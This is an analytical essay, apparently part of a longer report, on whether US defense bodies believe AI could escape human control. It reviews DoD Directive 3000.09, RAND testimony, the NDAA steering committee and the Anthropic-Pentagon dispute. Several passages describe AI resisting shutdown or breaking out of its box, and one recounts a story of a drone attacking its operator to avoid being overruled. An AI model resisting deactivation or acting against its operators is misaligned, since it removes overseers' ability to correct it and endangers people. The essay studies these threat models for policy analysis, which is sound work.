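When an interviewer asked Richard Pipes in 1986 what the Soviet nuclear buildup had meant, he answered, "I think they tell us what it meant. We don't have to guess" (*War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes, 1986*, American Archive of Public Broadcasting). He also pointed to what the Soviets had built, including hardened missile silos and shelters for the leadership, but he did not claim that they wanted a war.

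Raymond Garthoff, who had taken part in arms-control negotiations with the Soviets, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that Soviet political and military leaders saw mutual deterrence as basically stable and as the best way to avoid nuclear war, and that the political leaders had given up the goal of military superiority. He relied mainly on open publications and on conversations with Soviet diplomats.

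Both men could find quotations to support their views. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, publicly called nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness", according to Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions*. Pipes's supporters could answer that such statements were meant for foreigners. The Hoover Institution, in a note recommending his article, describes a Soviet effort to persuade Americans that Moscow thought about nuclear weapons the way they did, while the Soviet military set out its own views in a huge professional literature, most of it secret. The two sides disagreed about which texts to believe, which the texts themselves couldn't settle.

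### What Soviet officials said afterwards

As the Soviet Union collapsed, the American analyst John Hines began interviewing the people who had planned its nuclear forces. The interviews led to *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study by the contractor BDM for the Pentagon. Hines also used them in his doctoral thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, 1995).

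The officials described a leadership that dreaded nuclear war. In 1968, the head of the leading Soviet missile research institute presented calculations to a Defense Ministry council showing that the Soviet Union could not win one, even if it struck first. In 1972, the leadership took part in an exercise that began with a simulated American attack, which was assumed to have killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85% of the country's industry. A general who was there remembered that Brezhnev turned pale when he had to press a button to retaliate, and asked his defense minister more than once whether this was really an exercise.

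Officials suppressed or altered such findings to protect morale. After 1972, modelers used assumptions that made the predicted destruction look smaller, such as a higher rate of warhead failure. Vitalii Tsygichko, who had modeled nuclear war for the General Staff, told Hines that the Soviet Union needed to keep up an official belief in victory for ideological reasons. So the writings Pipes read did show an institutional commitment, but they were weak evidence that Soviet leaders believed socialism would prevail, because officers would have gone on writing this whether or not their leaders believed it.

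Garthoff was wrong about other things. The officials confirmed Pipes's view that the Soviet Union had sought nuclear superiority, considered the balance unstable, and never accepted its own vulnerability as desirable. But Pipes wrongly inferred that the Soviet Union expected to win a nuclear war because it rejected mutual assured destruction and seriously prepared to fight.

The interviews are an imperfect record of what officials believed. Former officials had strong reasons to present themselves as sober men who had never believed in a winnable war, and Hines acknowledges that memory can be selective and self-promoting. He tried to compensate by asking people from different organizations the same questions, separately where he could. They still disagreed on some basic facts, including whether the Soviet Union had ever deployed "Dead Hand", a system for launching its missiles automatically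 after an attack. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded by its claim that the arms industry had driven the size of the Soviet arsenal.

The witnesses also do not completely agree about belief. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) summarizes the study as finding that nobody in the leadership believed the country could survive a nuclear war. But General Andriian Danilevich, one of the best-informed witnesses, told Hines that people had accepted the possibility of survival until the early 1980s. The safest conclusion is that the leaders had little confidence in victory, and that some of them may have been more hopeful than the secret studies justified.

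### How the analysts went wrong

Hines had worked among these analysts in the 1980s and argued with many of them, so he was not neutral. But most of the errors he describes are easy to repeat when reading Chinese texts.

The Soviet leadership was divided, but many analysts assumed that it held a single view and dismissed evidence of any other as propaganda. In 1969 the leadership agreed to build missiles that could survive an attack and retaliate. Andrei Grechko, the defense minister, signed the decision and then obstructed it for years because he preferred a larger force that could strike first. Analysts who quoted Grechko's side were reporting a real Soviet position, but it ultimately lost.

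In the early 1980s, some also cited Soviet statements from the 1950s and 1960s as though nothing had changed. Citing a 2019 article about AI carries a similar risk, because it predates the chatbot ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022.

Translation made things worse. Some American linguists rendered *voina*, the ordinary Russian word for war, as "war-fighting", which made routine military writing sound like a doctrine. Soviet translators did much the same, calling American deterrence *ustrashenie* ("frightening") and Soviet deterrence *sderzhivanie* ("restraint"). A translator who always renders *shikong* as "escape from human control" would likewise create false evidence of belief.

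The open texts could mislead even analysts who read them correctly. In 1966 the Soviet military produced two textbooks on tactics with nearly identical titles and the same general as editor. The public one was mostly about nuclear combat, and the secret one was entirely about fighting with conventional weapons under the threat of nuclear attack. Hines notes that Soviet planners hid their interest in more limited options because they wanted the West to expect a massive response to any nuclear strike. A military that wants to deter its enemies has a reason to sound more certain than it is, and the PLA may have the same reason when it writes about how well it controls its machines.

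Hardware was not necessarily better evidence of belief than words. American analysts took hardened silos as proof that the Soviets were preparing to fight and survive a nuclear war. The silos' main Soviet supporters wanted them to deter an attack by preserving the country's ability to retaliate. A Chinese order for more reliable shutdown systems would be just as ambiguous, because engineers would want them for a malfunctioning drone as well as for an AI that might resist shutdown.

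Analysts compared different kinds of texts. Soviet generals wrote publicly about war, while the best-known American writers on nuclear strategy were political scientists and lawyers who wrote about preventing it. The officers who planned American nuclear strikes did so in secret. The comparison made the Soviet Union look eager to fight and the United States look committed to peace, although both had detailed plans for nuclear war.

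## What Directive 3000.09 guards against

Directive 3000.09 has a fairly narrow stated purpose. It assigns responsibilities for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and sets guidelines to make failures "that could lead to unintended engagements" rarer and less harmful.

### Failures and unintended engagements

The directive's glossary defines "failure" broadly. A weapon fails if it loses some of its intended functions, seems to lose them, or can't "perform as intended or designed". The listed causes include malfunctions, coding errors, human error, poor interaction between people and machines, and degraded communications. An enemy can also cause a failure by jamming or deceiving the weapon, attacking its software, or infiltrating the factories that supply its parts. The list ends with "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" and is explicitly incomplete.

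An unintended engagement is a use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target. It also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Both Patriot shootings in 2003 would qualify. The current definition would also include a missile that missed a friendly aircraft, which the 2012 definition would have excluded because it covered only force that caused damage.

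The department accepts some risk of such accidents. In 2023 it added a sentence to the definition of failure, explaining that the goal is to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". A military could always get the lowest possible risk by never firing. Accepting some risk is a sensible way to regulate accidents that happen at some rate and that an army can survive. It is less suited to a machine that might permanently escape its controllers, because even a single case could be unacceptable.

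### How a weapon gets approved

Suppose the Army wants a drone that searches a valley for half an hour and attacks any enemy tank of a certain model without further human approval. Under the directive, it would be an autonomous weapon. It wouldn't count as semi-autonomous, because its operator would have chosen a model of tank rather than a specific target group as the glossary defines it, such as a particular formation of tanks.

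The drone's designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the directive doesn't define. Just Security cites a 2016 statement by the US Mission to the United Nations that the phrase is deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment depends on where and how a weapon operates. The directive doesn't require anyone to approve each attack or watch the drone all the time. A commander might meet the standard by establishing that only enemy tanks will be in the valley during that half hour, if the officials who review the weapon agree.

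The drone must also complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. A drone that has lost its radio link can't get that input, so it has to break off. The rule is weak because it depends on the drone detecting that it has reached a limit. If its navigation is faulty, it may leave the valley without detecting the error.

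Next, engineers check that the drone's hardware and software meet their specifications and suit their purpose, and the military runs realistic trials against an adversary that adapts. Testers must analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behavior that nobody designed. If the drone uses AI, they must also confirm before fielding that its algorithms can be reprogrammed on new data quickly enough to correct unintended behavior that appears in service. Operators need a display that clearly shows what the drone will do by itself, and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

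Three senior officials must approve the drone before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They verify, among other things, that the design limits the risk to bystanders and that lawyers have reviewed it. If the Army later makes substantial changes to the drone's algorithms, missions or targets, it must get new approvals.

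Many weapons skip this senior review, though they still have to meet the directive's other standards:

- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous. They may select only "materiel" targets, which means equipment as opposed to people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel.
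- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some kinds of jamming.

A Patriot battery guarding an air base would probably fall under the second exemption, so it might not need the senior officials' approval, even though Patriots have killed friendly aircrew. The imaginary tank-hunting drone would need that approval. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

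If the reviewers are satisfied, the Army may build and field the drone. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for emerging capabilities, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He said the new version was "not a major policy change". Human Rights Watch (2023) considered the directive an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons, but agreed that it did not radically change the 2012 policy.

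### The governable principle

In 2023 the department added its five ethical principles for AI to the directive. The principles, which the secretary of defense had adopted in February 2020, require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. To be governable, a system must fulfill its intended functions, and the department must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The department must also have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

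This principle comes closer to the subject of escape than anything else in the directive, and an official who feared escape would have no reason to object to it. It doesn't specify a cause for the unintended behavior, so it would apply to an AI that deceived its operators as well as to a drone that mistook a truck for a tank. It also applies beyond weapons, since the department adopted it for its AI capabilities in general.

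But the principle treats deactivation as a feature that engineers can build in, like brakes on a truck. The directive has no instructions for testing whether a system would try to prevent its own deactivation. The required tests of reprogramming are about speed, and the anti-tamper mechanisms are meant to keep outsiders from interfering. Someone who expected a system to resist deactivation would probably want tests that give it a chance to do so.

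### What happened to "loss of control"

The phrase "loss of control" appears eleven times in the 2012 directive and not at all in the 2023 one. This change in wording does not necessarily mean that the Pentagon stopped worrying about losing control of its weapons.

In three of the eleven places, Directive 3000.09 has "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". This refers to a hacker or enemy taking over a weapon, which has little to do with escape. The other eight places leave out "to unauthorized parties". The shorter phrase is probably an abbreviation, because its first use, in the enclosure on testing, refers back to a paragraph that has the full wording. A reader could still take it to include a drone that nobody controls.

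Even on the broader reading, the phrase isn't good evidence that the Department of Defense believed a system might escape. In six of the eight places where the phrase appears, the loss of control results from "failures", and the causes of failure listed in 2012 are nearly the same as those in the current glossary. The department kept all of this language in its 2017 revision, which updated only titles and references.

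The 2023 text drops the phrase from seven passages and replaces it in the other four with a reference to interference by unauthorized parties. Interference is broader than a takeover, because an enemy who feeds a drone false signals interferes with it without controlling it. Horowitz told reporters that the update was meant to clarify the directive's language, and removing an ambiguous phrase fits that aim. The change therefore doesn't show that anyone at the Pentagon became less worried about escape.

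Other changes matter more for the question of control:

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training should achieve | "Ensure" that weapons function as anticipated | Provide "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Emergent behavior | Analyze behavior that results from complex environments | Analyze it, with no cause specified |
| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms must not select new targets | No separate rule |
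| Correcting behavior after fielding | Retest the weapon after any change | Also show that it can be reprogrammed quickly enough |
| AI principles | None | Five, including the ability to deactivate |

Of the clauses in the 2012 directive, the lost-communications rule dealt most directly with weapons that operators could no longer contact. Its removal probably makes less difference than it seems to, because a drone designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would not meet the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon and would therefore normally need senior review.

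In 2012 the department expected surprises to come from the battlefield. The new wording on emergent behavior in the 2023 directive also covers surprises that originate in the AI itself, such as an unexpected strategy that a system learned in training. A tester could cite this clause as authority to look for resistance to shutdown, although it doesn't require such a test.

### Unreliable weapons or escape

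Directive 3000.09 clearly warns about unreliability, according to the five-question test for interpreting a warning. The causes of failure it lists include malfunction, unforeseen situations and enemy interference, and "human error" could include an operator trusting a machine too much. It does not describe a weapon resisting correction. It addresses harm to people and objects that nobody meant to attack. Its provisions on AI concern weapons that engineers can specify and test now, and do not mention AGI. The remedies are better design, testing, training, senior review and deactivation.

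The directive also omits escalation. Ships that return fire automatically could start a war even if nothing happened that the directive defines as a failure or an unintended engagement. American officials have thought about accidental war, so the omission of a danger from this directive is only weak evidence that nobody in the department takes it seriously.

The directive's scope is another reason for caution. It doesn't apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. These categories include many of the systems that seem most capable of escaping. A program built to break into enemy networks has more of the skills needed to copy itself to other computers than a drone that recognizes tanks. A general-purpose AI at headquarters might be able to deceive the officers who use it. If Pentagon leaders feared such systems, they would have had little reason to express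 that fear in a directive on weapons.

Suppose, for illustration, that a weapons directive would leave out escape 95% of the time if the department's leaders believed in it, and 99% of the time if they didn't. A reader who started with a 20% probability that they believe in it should lower this only to about 19% after finding no mention of escape in the directive.

The directive's scope doesn't explain every omission. It covers AI inside autonomous weapons, so it would have applied to the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story, which attacked its operator to avoid being overruled, if that drone had existed. The drafters could have required a test for that kind of behavior. They may not have done so because they were writing before much of the public discussion of AI systems that resist shutdown. The directive took effect only eight weeks after ChatGPT appeared and four months before Hamilton told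 his story.

The directive's scope is also open to dispute. The software company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out actions in several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such systems would fall under the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS wants a broader definition that would cover any AI agent within the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". If the Pentagon adopted that scope and still included nothing about resistance to correction, the omission would be considerably stronger evidence of the Pentagon's beliefs than it is now.

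The most we can conclude from the 2023 text is that the department has committed itself to preventing unreliable weapons from attacking the wrong targets, and that it assumes people will be able to switch such weapons off. The directive doesn't show whether the department's leaders believe that some other AI could escape.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered the update as part of a broader memorandum on AI in national security. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the purpose of reviewing such guidance every year is to keep pace with the "rapidly advancing AI frontier".

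The memorandum calls for "AI systems that respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The White House defines the chain of command as a succession of people who exercise authority, and the memorandum shows more concern about losing control to suppliers and other people than about machines disobeying. It tells agencies to make sure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

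The memorandum also requires military AI to be "steerable", meaning that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. This goes further than the 2023 directive, which is mainly about what weapons do and whether people can stop them. This requirement would help guard against an AI that might work against its operators, but also against one that merely misunderstood its task. The updated directive has to be consistent with this policy, so it may well include the term "steerable".

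To reassure critics, a Defense Department official told NOTUS for its June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department maintains in the directive "that a human operator has always been in the loop" when it uses autonomous capabilities. This misdescribes the 2023 text, which doesn't contain the phrase "in the loop" and whose senior review exists to consider weapons that can attack without further human involvement. The official may have been describing current practice. Just Security's reading is that the US military doesn't currently authorize any fully autonomous offensive weapon, but it also notes that the department has never directly denied deploying one.

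Horowitz, who had left the Pentagon by then, told NOTUS that he and his colleagues had drafted the 2023 version to adapt to new technologies. He was not especially worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in its weapons. Commanders have a strong interest in weapons that work, but this reassurance applies to the danger the directive already addresses. A system could perform very reliably in every test and still resist correction in a situation nobody had tested.

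Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, was more concerned that the department would move too fast and take people out of decisions to kill. He wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask what considerations were shaping the update, but had not received an answer when NOTUS spoke to him.

Horowitz also thought Congress could usefully write the human role into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee had already proposed this in its draft of the annual defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027, which it finished on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the draft would make the directive's senior review a legal requirement and elaborate on "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to let operators supervise them and intervene, have fail-safe mechanisms for returning to manual control, and keep records of how they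 selected targets. The department would collect reports of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses in one place. The draft would also bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

These provisions would make the directive harder for a future secretary to weaken, but they rest on the same assumptions. The senators expect fail-safe mechanisms to work if engineers build them properly. They also support autonomous weapons in general, and in their draft they urge the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The record of near misses could be the most useful part for the question of escape, because it would give the military an official place to report the incident if a weapon ever resisted an operator's command.

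Liang thought it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the Senate provisions. The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but leaves more of the policy's content up to the department. The Senate draft would give much of the testing work to the Pentagon's director of operational testing, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two thirds.

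No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the 90-day deadline passed. The department may be late, or it may have issued a revision without publicizing it. The January 2023 version remains the latest known text, so outsiders can't tell which clauses have changed.

The Pentagon has not waited for it before expanding its use of autonomous weapons. Two months after Hegseth proposed a new command for autonomous warfare, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on guidance for setting it up. There is also evidence that written rules don't fully determine what the department builds. In October 2026 a congressional watchdog reported that military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible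 AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The ability to deactivate a system is one of the department's published principles, but including it in a directive doesn't prove that every program office has built and tested an off switch.

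## US defense writing on general-purpose and highly capable AI

Directive 3000.09 covers weapons, so a chatbot that copies itself to other computers falls outside its scope. If American defense institutions believe that AI could escape human control, that belief is more likely to appear in what they and their advisers write about general-purpose AI. At least one such text plainly describes a machine that resists being turned off, though its author was giving only his personal views.

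### The commission of 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018 to advise it and the president. According to The Cipher Brief's *A New Warfighting Paradigm*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chairman. The commission was prestigious but had no authority over the Department of Defense. It published its final report in 2021.

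In its chapter on weapons, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence judged that existing Pentagon procedures could produce "safe and reliable" autonomous weapons. The commission opposed a global ban on them, partly because nobody could verify that other countries were obeying it.

Their greatest worry was a war that nobody intended. Weapons might fail to perform as designed, interact in untested ways, or misread an opponent's signals, and automated fighting would leave less time to de-escalate. NSCAI mentions the fear of "inadvertent and uncontrollable conflict escalation", where "uncontrollable" describes the conflict. The proposed remedies address that fear and include more testing, talks with Russia and China, and a public pledge that only humans will authorize the use of nuclear weapons.

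The commissioners thought that less predictable weapons need more supervision. An autonomous weapon that operates for a long time in a city, where conditions change quickly, may need a human to authorize its next steps more often than a similar weapon underwater.

NSCAI's chapter on testing, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, is more candid about what is unknown. The commissioners wrote that AI systems are brittle near the limits of their competence and that those limits are hard to identify in advance. They wanted designers to build in monitoring that catches errors. In a footnote, they warned that the monitoring itself needs protection, but only from outside espionage and tampering. Someone who expected an AI to work against its overseers would also want to protect the monitoring from the AI.

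NSCAI gave AGI one paragraph in the January 2021 draft of its report. The commission called breakthroughs "decades away and in no way guaranteed" but still urged the United States to work toward more human-like AI. The paragraph doesn't discuss whether people could control such AI. The forecast is probably part of the reason, since few people plan how to contain a machine they don't expect for decades.

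### A RAND analyst before the Senate

RAND is a nonprofit research organization that does much of its work for the US military. In February 2025, two of its analysts, Jim Mitre and Joel Predd, published a paper on what AGI would mean for national security. The following month, Mitre presented the paper's argument to the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre 2025). He asked the senators what the government would do if a company announced a model that could match a million of the world's best programmers.

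Four of the five problems could arise without an AI escaping human control. AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that disables the enemy's ability to retaliate. It might shift the balance of power toward whichever states adopt it best, or help amateurs make dangerous weapons. The race to build AGI might also start a war.

The remaining problem is "artificial entities". An AGI that is good at programming might "break out of the box" and act across the internet in ways its designers never intended. In the extreme case, Mitre said, its goals would give it a reason to "resist being turned off". This counts as escape under any definition, because the system's own objectives cause the behavior and the system works against correction.

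It is much weaker evidence of what the Pentagon thinks. Mitre stated that the opinions were his own, not those of RAND or its sponsors. He said only that AGI "might" or "could" do these things, without giving a probability. For the claim about shutdown, he cited 2023 Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a leading academic AI researcher, so this worry is partly borrowed, as some worries in PLA writing also are.

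In a June 2025 talk summarized by NSI (2025), Mitre included a loss-of-control scenario among the contingencies the government should plan for. He also stressed that progress on one of the five problems could make another worse. For example, a government that hurries to get the decisive weapon first has less time to find out whether its AGI will shut down when ordered to.

RAND has since run exercises in which players act as the president's senior security advisers during an AGI crisis. RAND initiated the exercises itself and funded them from gifts and its own income, so they don't show that the Pentagon was interested in the subject.

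Other writers close to the government have raised the same question with similar disclaimers. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), writing from the National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence officers, discussed the control of advanced AI in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* and noted that their views were not official policy. A 2024 government-commissioned study went further and warned of human extinction through "weaponization and loss of control", according to Fox Business' *US-funded report issues urgent AI warning of 'uncontrollable' systems turning on humans*. Commissioning the study did not commit the government to its conclusions.

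### The committee Congress ordered

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chaired the subcommittee that heard Mitre. Four months after the hearing, he introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate (2025) to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Pentagon. House and Senate negotiators included such a panel, under the vaguer name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", in the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The act became law on 18 December 2025.

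The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), gives the committee very senior members. The deputy secretary co-chairs it with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who is the military's second-ranking officer. The second-ranking officer of each service is also a member. The secretary had to establish the committee by 1 April 2026. It must meet at least once every three months, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027. The unclassified part of that report must be public, but the report may include a classified annex. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

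The committee has six duties. It must write a policy for AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI, and forecast how such AI might develop. It must assess what adversaries are likely to do with AI, study how general-purpose AI would affect American commanders, and prepare defenses against hostile use. The sixth duty is a strategy for adopting advanced AI, which is where human control comes up. As part of that strategy, the committee must assess effects on commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" through technical, policy or other controls.

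That clause is the closest any binding American defense text comes to addressing whether people could stop an AGI, but it only requires a study. Congress didn't find that override might fail, and it didn't say why it might. The wording could reflect concern that a commander would trust the software too much or that an AI would disable its off switch.

The law also doesn't show what the Pentagon believes, because Congress wrote it and could have ordered this study whatever the department's leaders thought of the subject. It does show that the subject has become respectable enough for a defense bill. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption, and consider the committee among the most notable. Another provision, described in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*,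 requires the department to assess its major AI systems by 2028.

The committee appears to have published nothing by early December 2026, about eight weeks before its report was due.

### What the department and its people say

The department's own main 2026 text on AI is a January strategy subtitled *Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance*. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit for Congress, describes the strategy as seeking to prioritize speed. The department also has a "Responsible AI" approach, which is supposed to make its systems safe and trustworthy. The office that oversees this approach had filled only three of its 10 positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*. At about that time, the department reported 378 separate uses of AI.

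By June, 1.5 million Pentagon workers were using the Pentagon's internal AI platform, GenAI.mil, and Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, found officials openly pleased about it. This doesn't rule out a fear that AI will escape human control, because people can use today's chatbots to write reports while worrying about the systems that will replace those chatbots.

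If the department, the Joint Staff or one of the services made a public statement in 2026 about frontier models that are hard to contain, it drew little attention. Secrecy could explain some of the silence. At what appears to have been the same 2025 hearing, the U.S. Senate subcommittee first met in closed session with Cyber Command, the Pentagon's AI office and its research agency, DARPA. The public record includes only what the outside experts said.

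The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals between late April and mid-July 2026, providing a rare look at what individuals think. The results appear in Tkeshelashvili (2026), *AI and the Future of National Security*. Nearly half of the respondents were current or former Defense Department personnel. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance*, reported that dozens of current and former officials put the chance that humans lose control of AI at 10% or more. Most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years.

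The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* reports that over half of respondents considered the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI to be at or above the level they found acceptable. This group would include someone who thinks the risk is only one in a thousand, if that is also the most they would tolerate.

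The survey is still the best evidence that some people in American defense believe AI could do something like escape. It is much weaker evidence of how many people believe this, because the think tank ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, and people who already worry about the subject may have been more willing to answer. Respondents' other concerns were more ordinary. Cybersecurity Dive reports that they saw speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with AI threats, and feared that the government depends too much on AI companies for expertise.

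### The dispute with Anthropic

That dependence became the subject of a public dispute in early 2026. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had contract terms that barred use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It refused to remove the terms, and in February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions".

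One of these was to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government more typically uses this label for companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. The government also ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic and told military contractors not to do business with it, even on unrelated work.

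The courts disagreed about this. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude but couldn't punish Anthropic for refusing its terms (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). A month later a federal appeals court in Washington found "ample support" for the supply-chain risk label and upheld it, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

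Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in February that frontier models weren't yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he accepted that the country might eventually need them. Anthropic also wanted a person involved in any decision to kill, a position that Open Magazine's *The Claude War* describes as a refusal to let Claude "kill without a human hand".

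The Pentagon said it wanted human judgment too. The official who told NOTUS in June that a human is always in the loop added that responsibility for using AI lawfully lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". On this view, a supplier should not build its own limits into a product that soldiers use. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon wanted Claude for autonomous weapons and surveillance, but the Pentagon may have demanded the right to these uses without planning to exercise it.

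The two sides largely agreed that humans should decide, at least for now, but disagreed sharply about who should make that rule. Hegseth's department feared losing control of a military tool to Anthropic, while Anthropic feared that the military would trust it too much. Neither side's public case depended on Claude resisting its operators.

Anthropic has often warned elsewhere that advanced AI could escape human control, but when it had to persuade the Pentagon, it talked about reliability. A reader who had only its February statement might wrongly conclude that it worries only about faulty weapons. A general or a PLA engineer who writes only about reliability may likewise have broader concerns about AI.

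### Claude in the Maven system

During this dispute, the military was reportedly using Claude in combat. Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, detects and identifies objects in images and video so that commanders can find them quickly. The software company Palantir supplies the current version. Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

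Claude's part in this is unclear. NOTUS writes that Claude "reportedly" helped orchestrate the attacks, and says that models like it can analyze large amounts of data and help troops identify likely targets, which is well short of choosing targets alone. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026).

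One of the strikes hit a girls' school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Newsweek cites press reports that blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Amodei did not know whether Claude played any role in that strike, and Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the press reports are right, the failure was that people trusted bad data, as with the false report about the Chinese ship.

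The Pentagon's conduct suggests that its leaders did not regard Claude itself as a danger. They were trying to force the supplier to loosen its limits on the model in the same weeks that troops were reportedly using it in a major war. We can infer little from this about what they expect from AI that is several years more advanced.

### Have American defense writers moved past unreliable weapons?

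Applying the five questions to the main texts and to the dispute gives these results:

| Question | Commission (2021) | RAND testimony (2025) | Section 1535 (2025) | Anthropic dispute (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What causes the failure? | Faults, untested interactions, misread signals | The AGI's own goals | Not specified | For Anthropic, model errors; for the Pentagon, a supplier's limits |
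| Does the system work against correction? | No | Yes | Not specified | No |
| How far does the harm spread? | Possibly to nuclear war | Not specified | Not specified | To people attacked by mistake, or to military operations |
| Present weapon or future AI? | Present and near-future weapons | Future AGI | Future AI, including AGI | Present models |
| What remedy? | Testing, talks, human control of nuclear weapons | Contingency planning | Guardrails and human override | Contract limits, or a free hand for the military |

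There is a reasonable case that American defense thinking has changed. In 2021 a commission whose vice chairman was a former deputy secretary of defense estimated that AGI was decades away. Less than five years later, a law required the current deputy secretary and the country's second-ranking military officer to plan for AGI and to study whether commanders could override it. Senators on the Armed Services Committee had already heard in public that an AGI might resist being turned off. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum then required military AI to be "steerable" in its internal behavior. Many defense professionals, when asked, also said there was a substantial probability of losing control of AI.

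These pieces of evidence are not fully independent. The senator who chaired Mitre's hearing also introduced the bill for the committee, so the testimony and the law may reflect one politician's interest. The survey's sponsor wants people to take this risk seriously. Most importantly, the department wrote none of the three texts that come closest to discussing escape, which are an analyst's personal testimony, an order from Congress, and a questionnaire that officials answered as individuals. The department's own 2026 strategy was about moving faster on AI.

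Some critics think the interest in escape is a distraction. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world is too busy with imaginary doomsdays to notice a real one. Biddle may be right about priorities, but an error that nearly caused a war this spring doesn't make escape less likely later.

The reply is the stronger argument about what the Pentagon has committed itself to. People in American defense circles know the idea that AI could escape human control and can discuss it openly, and some of them believe it. But the department has not adopted that belief as its position in any of these texts.

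The steering committee's report could change this, but the law requires the committee to discuss human override, so the report would cover it even if every member thought the subject unimportant. A proposal Congress hadn't asked for, such as testing whether an AI would block its own shutdown, would be stronger evidence of the committee's beliefs.

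## PLA warnings about weapons and decision aids going out of control

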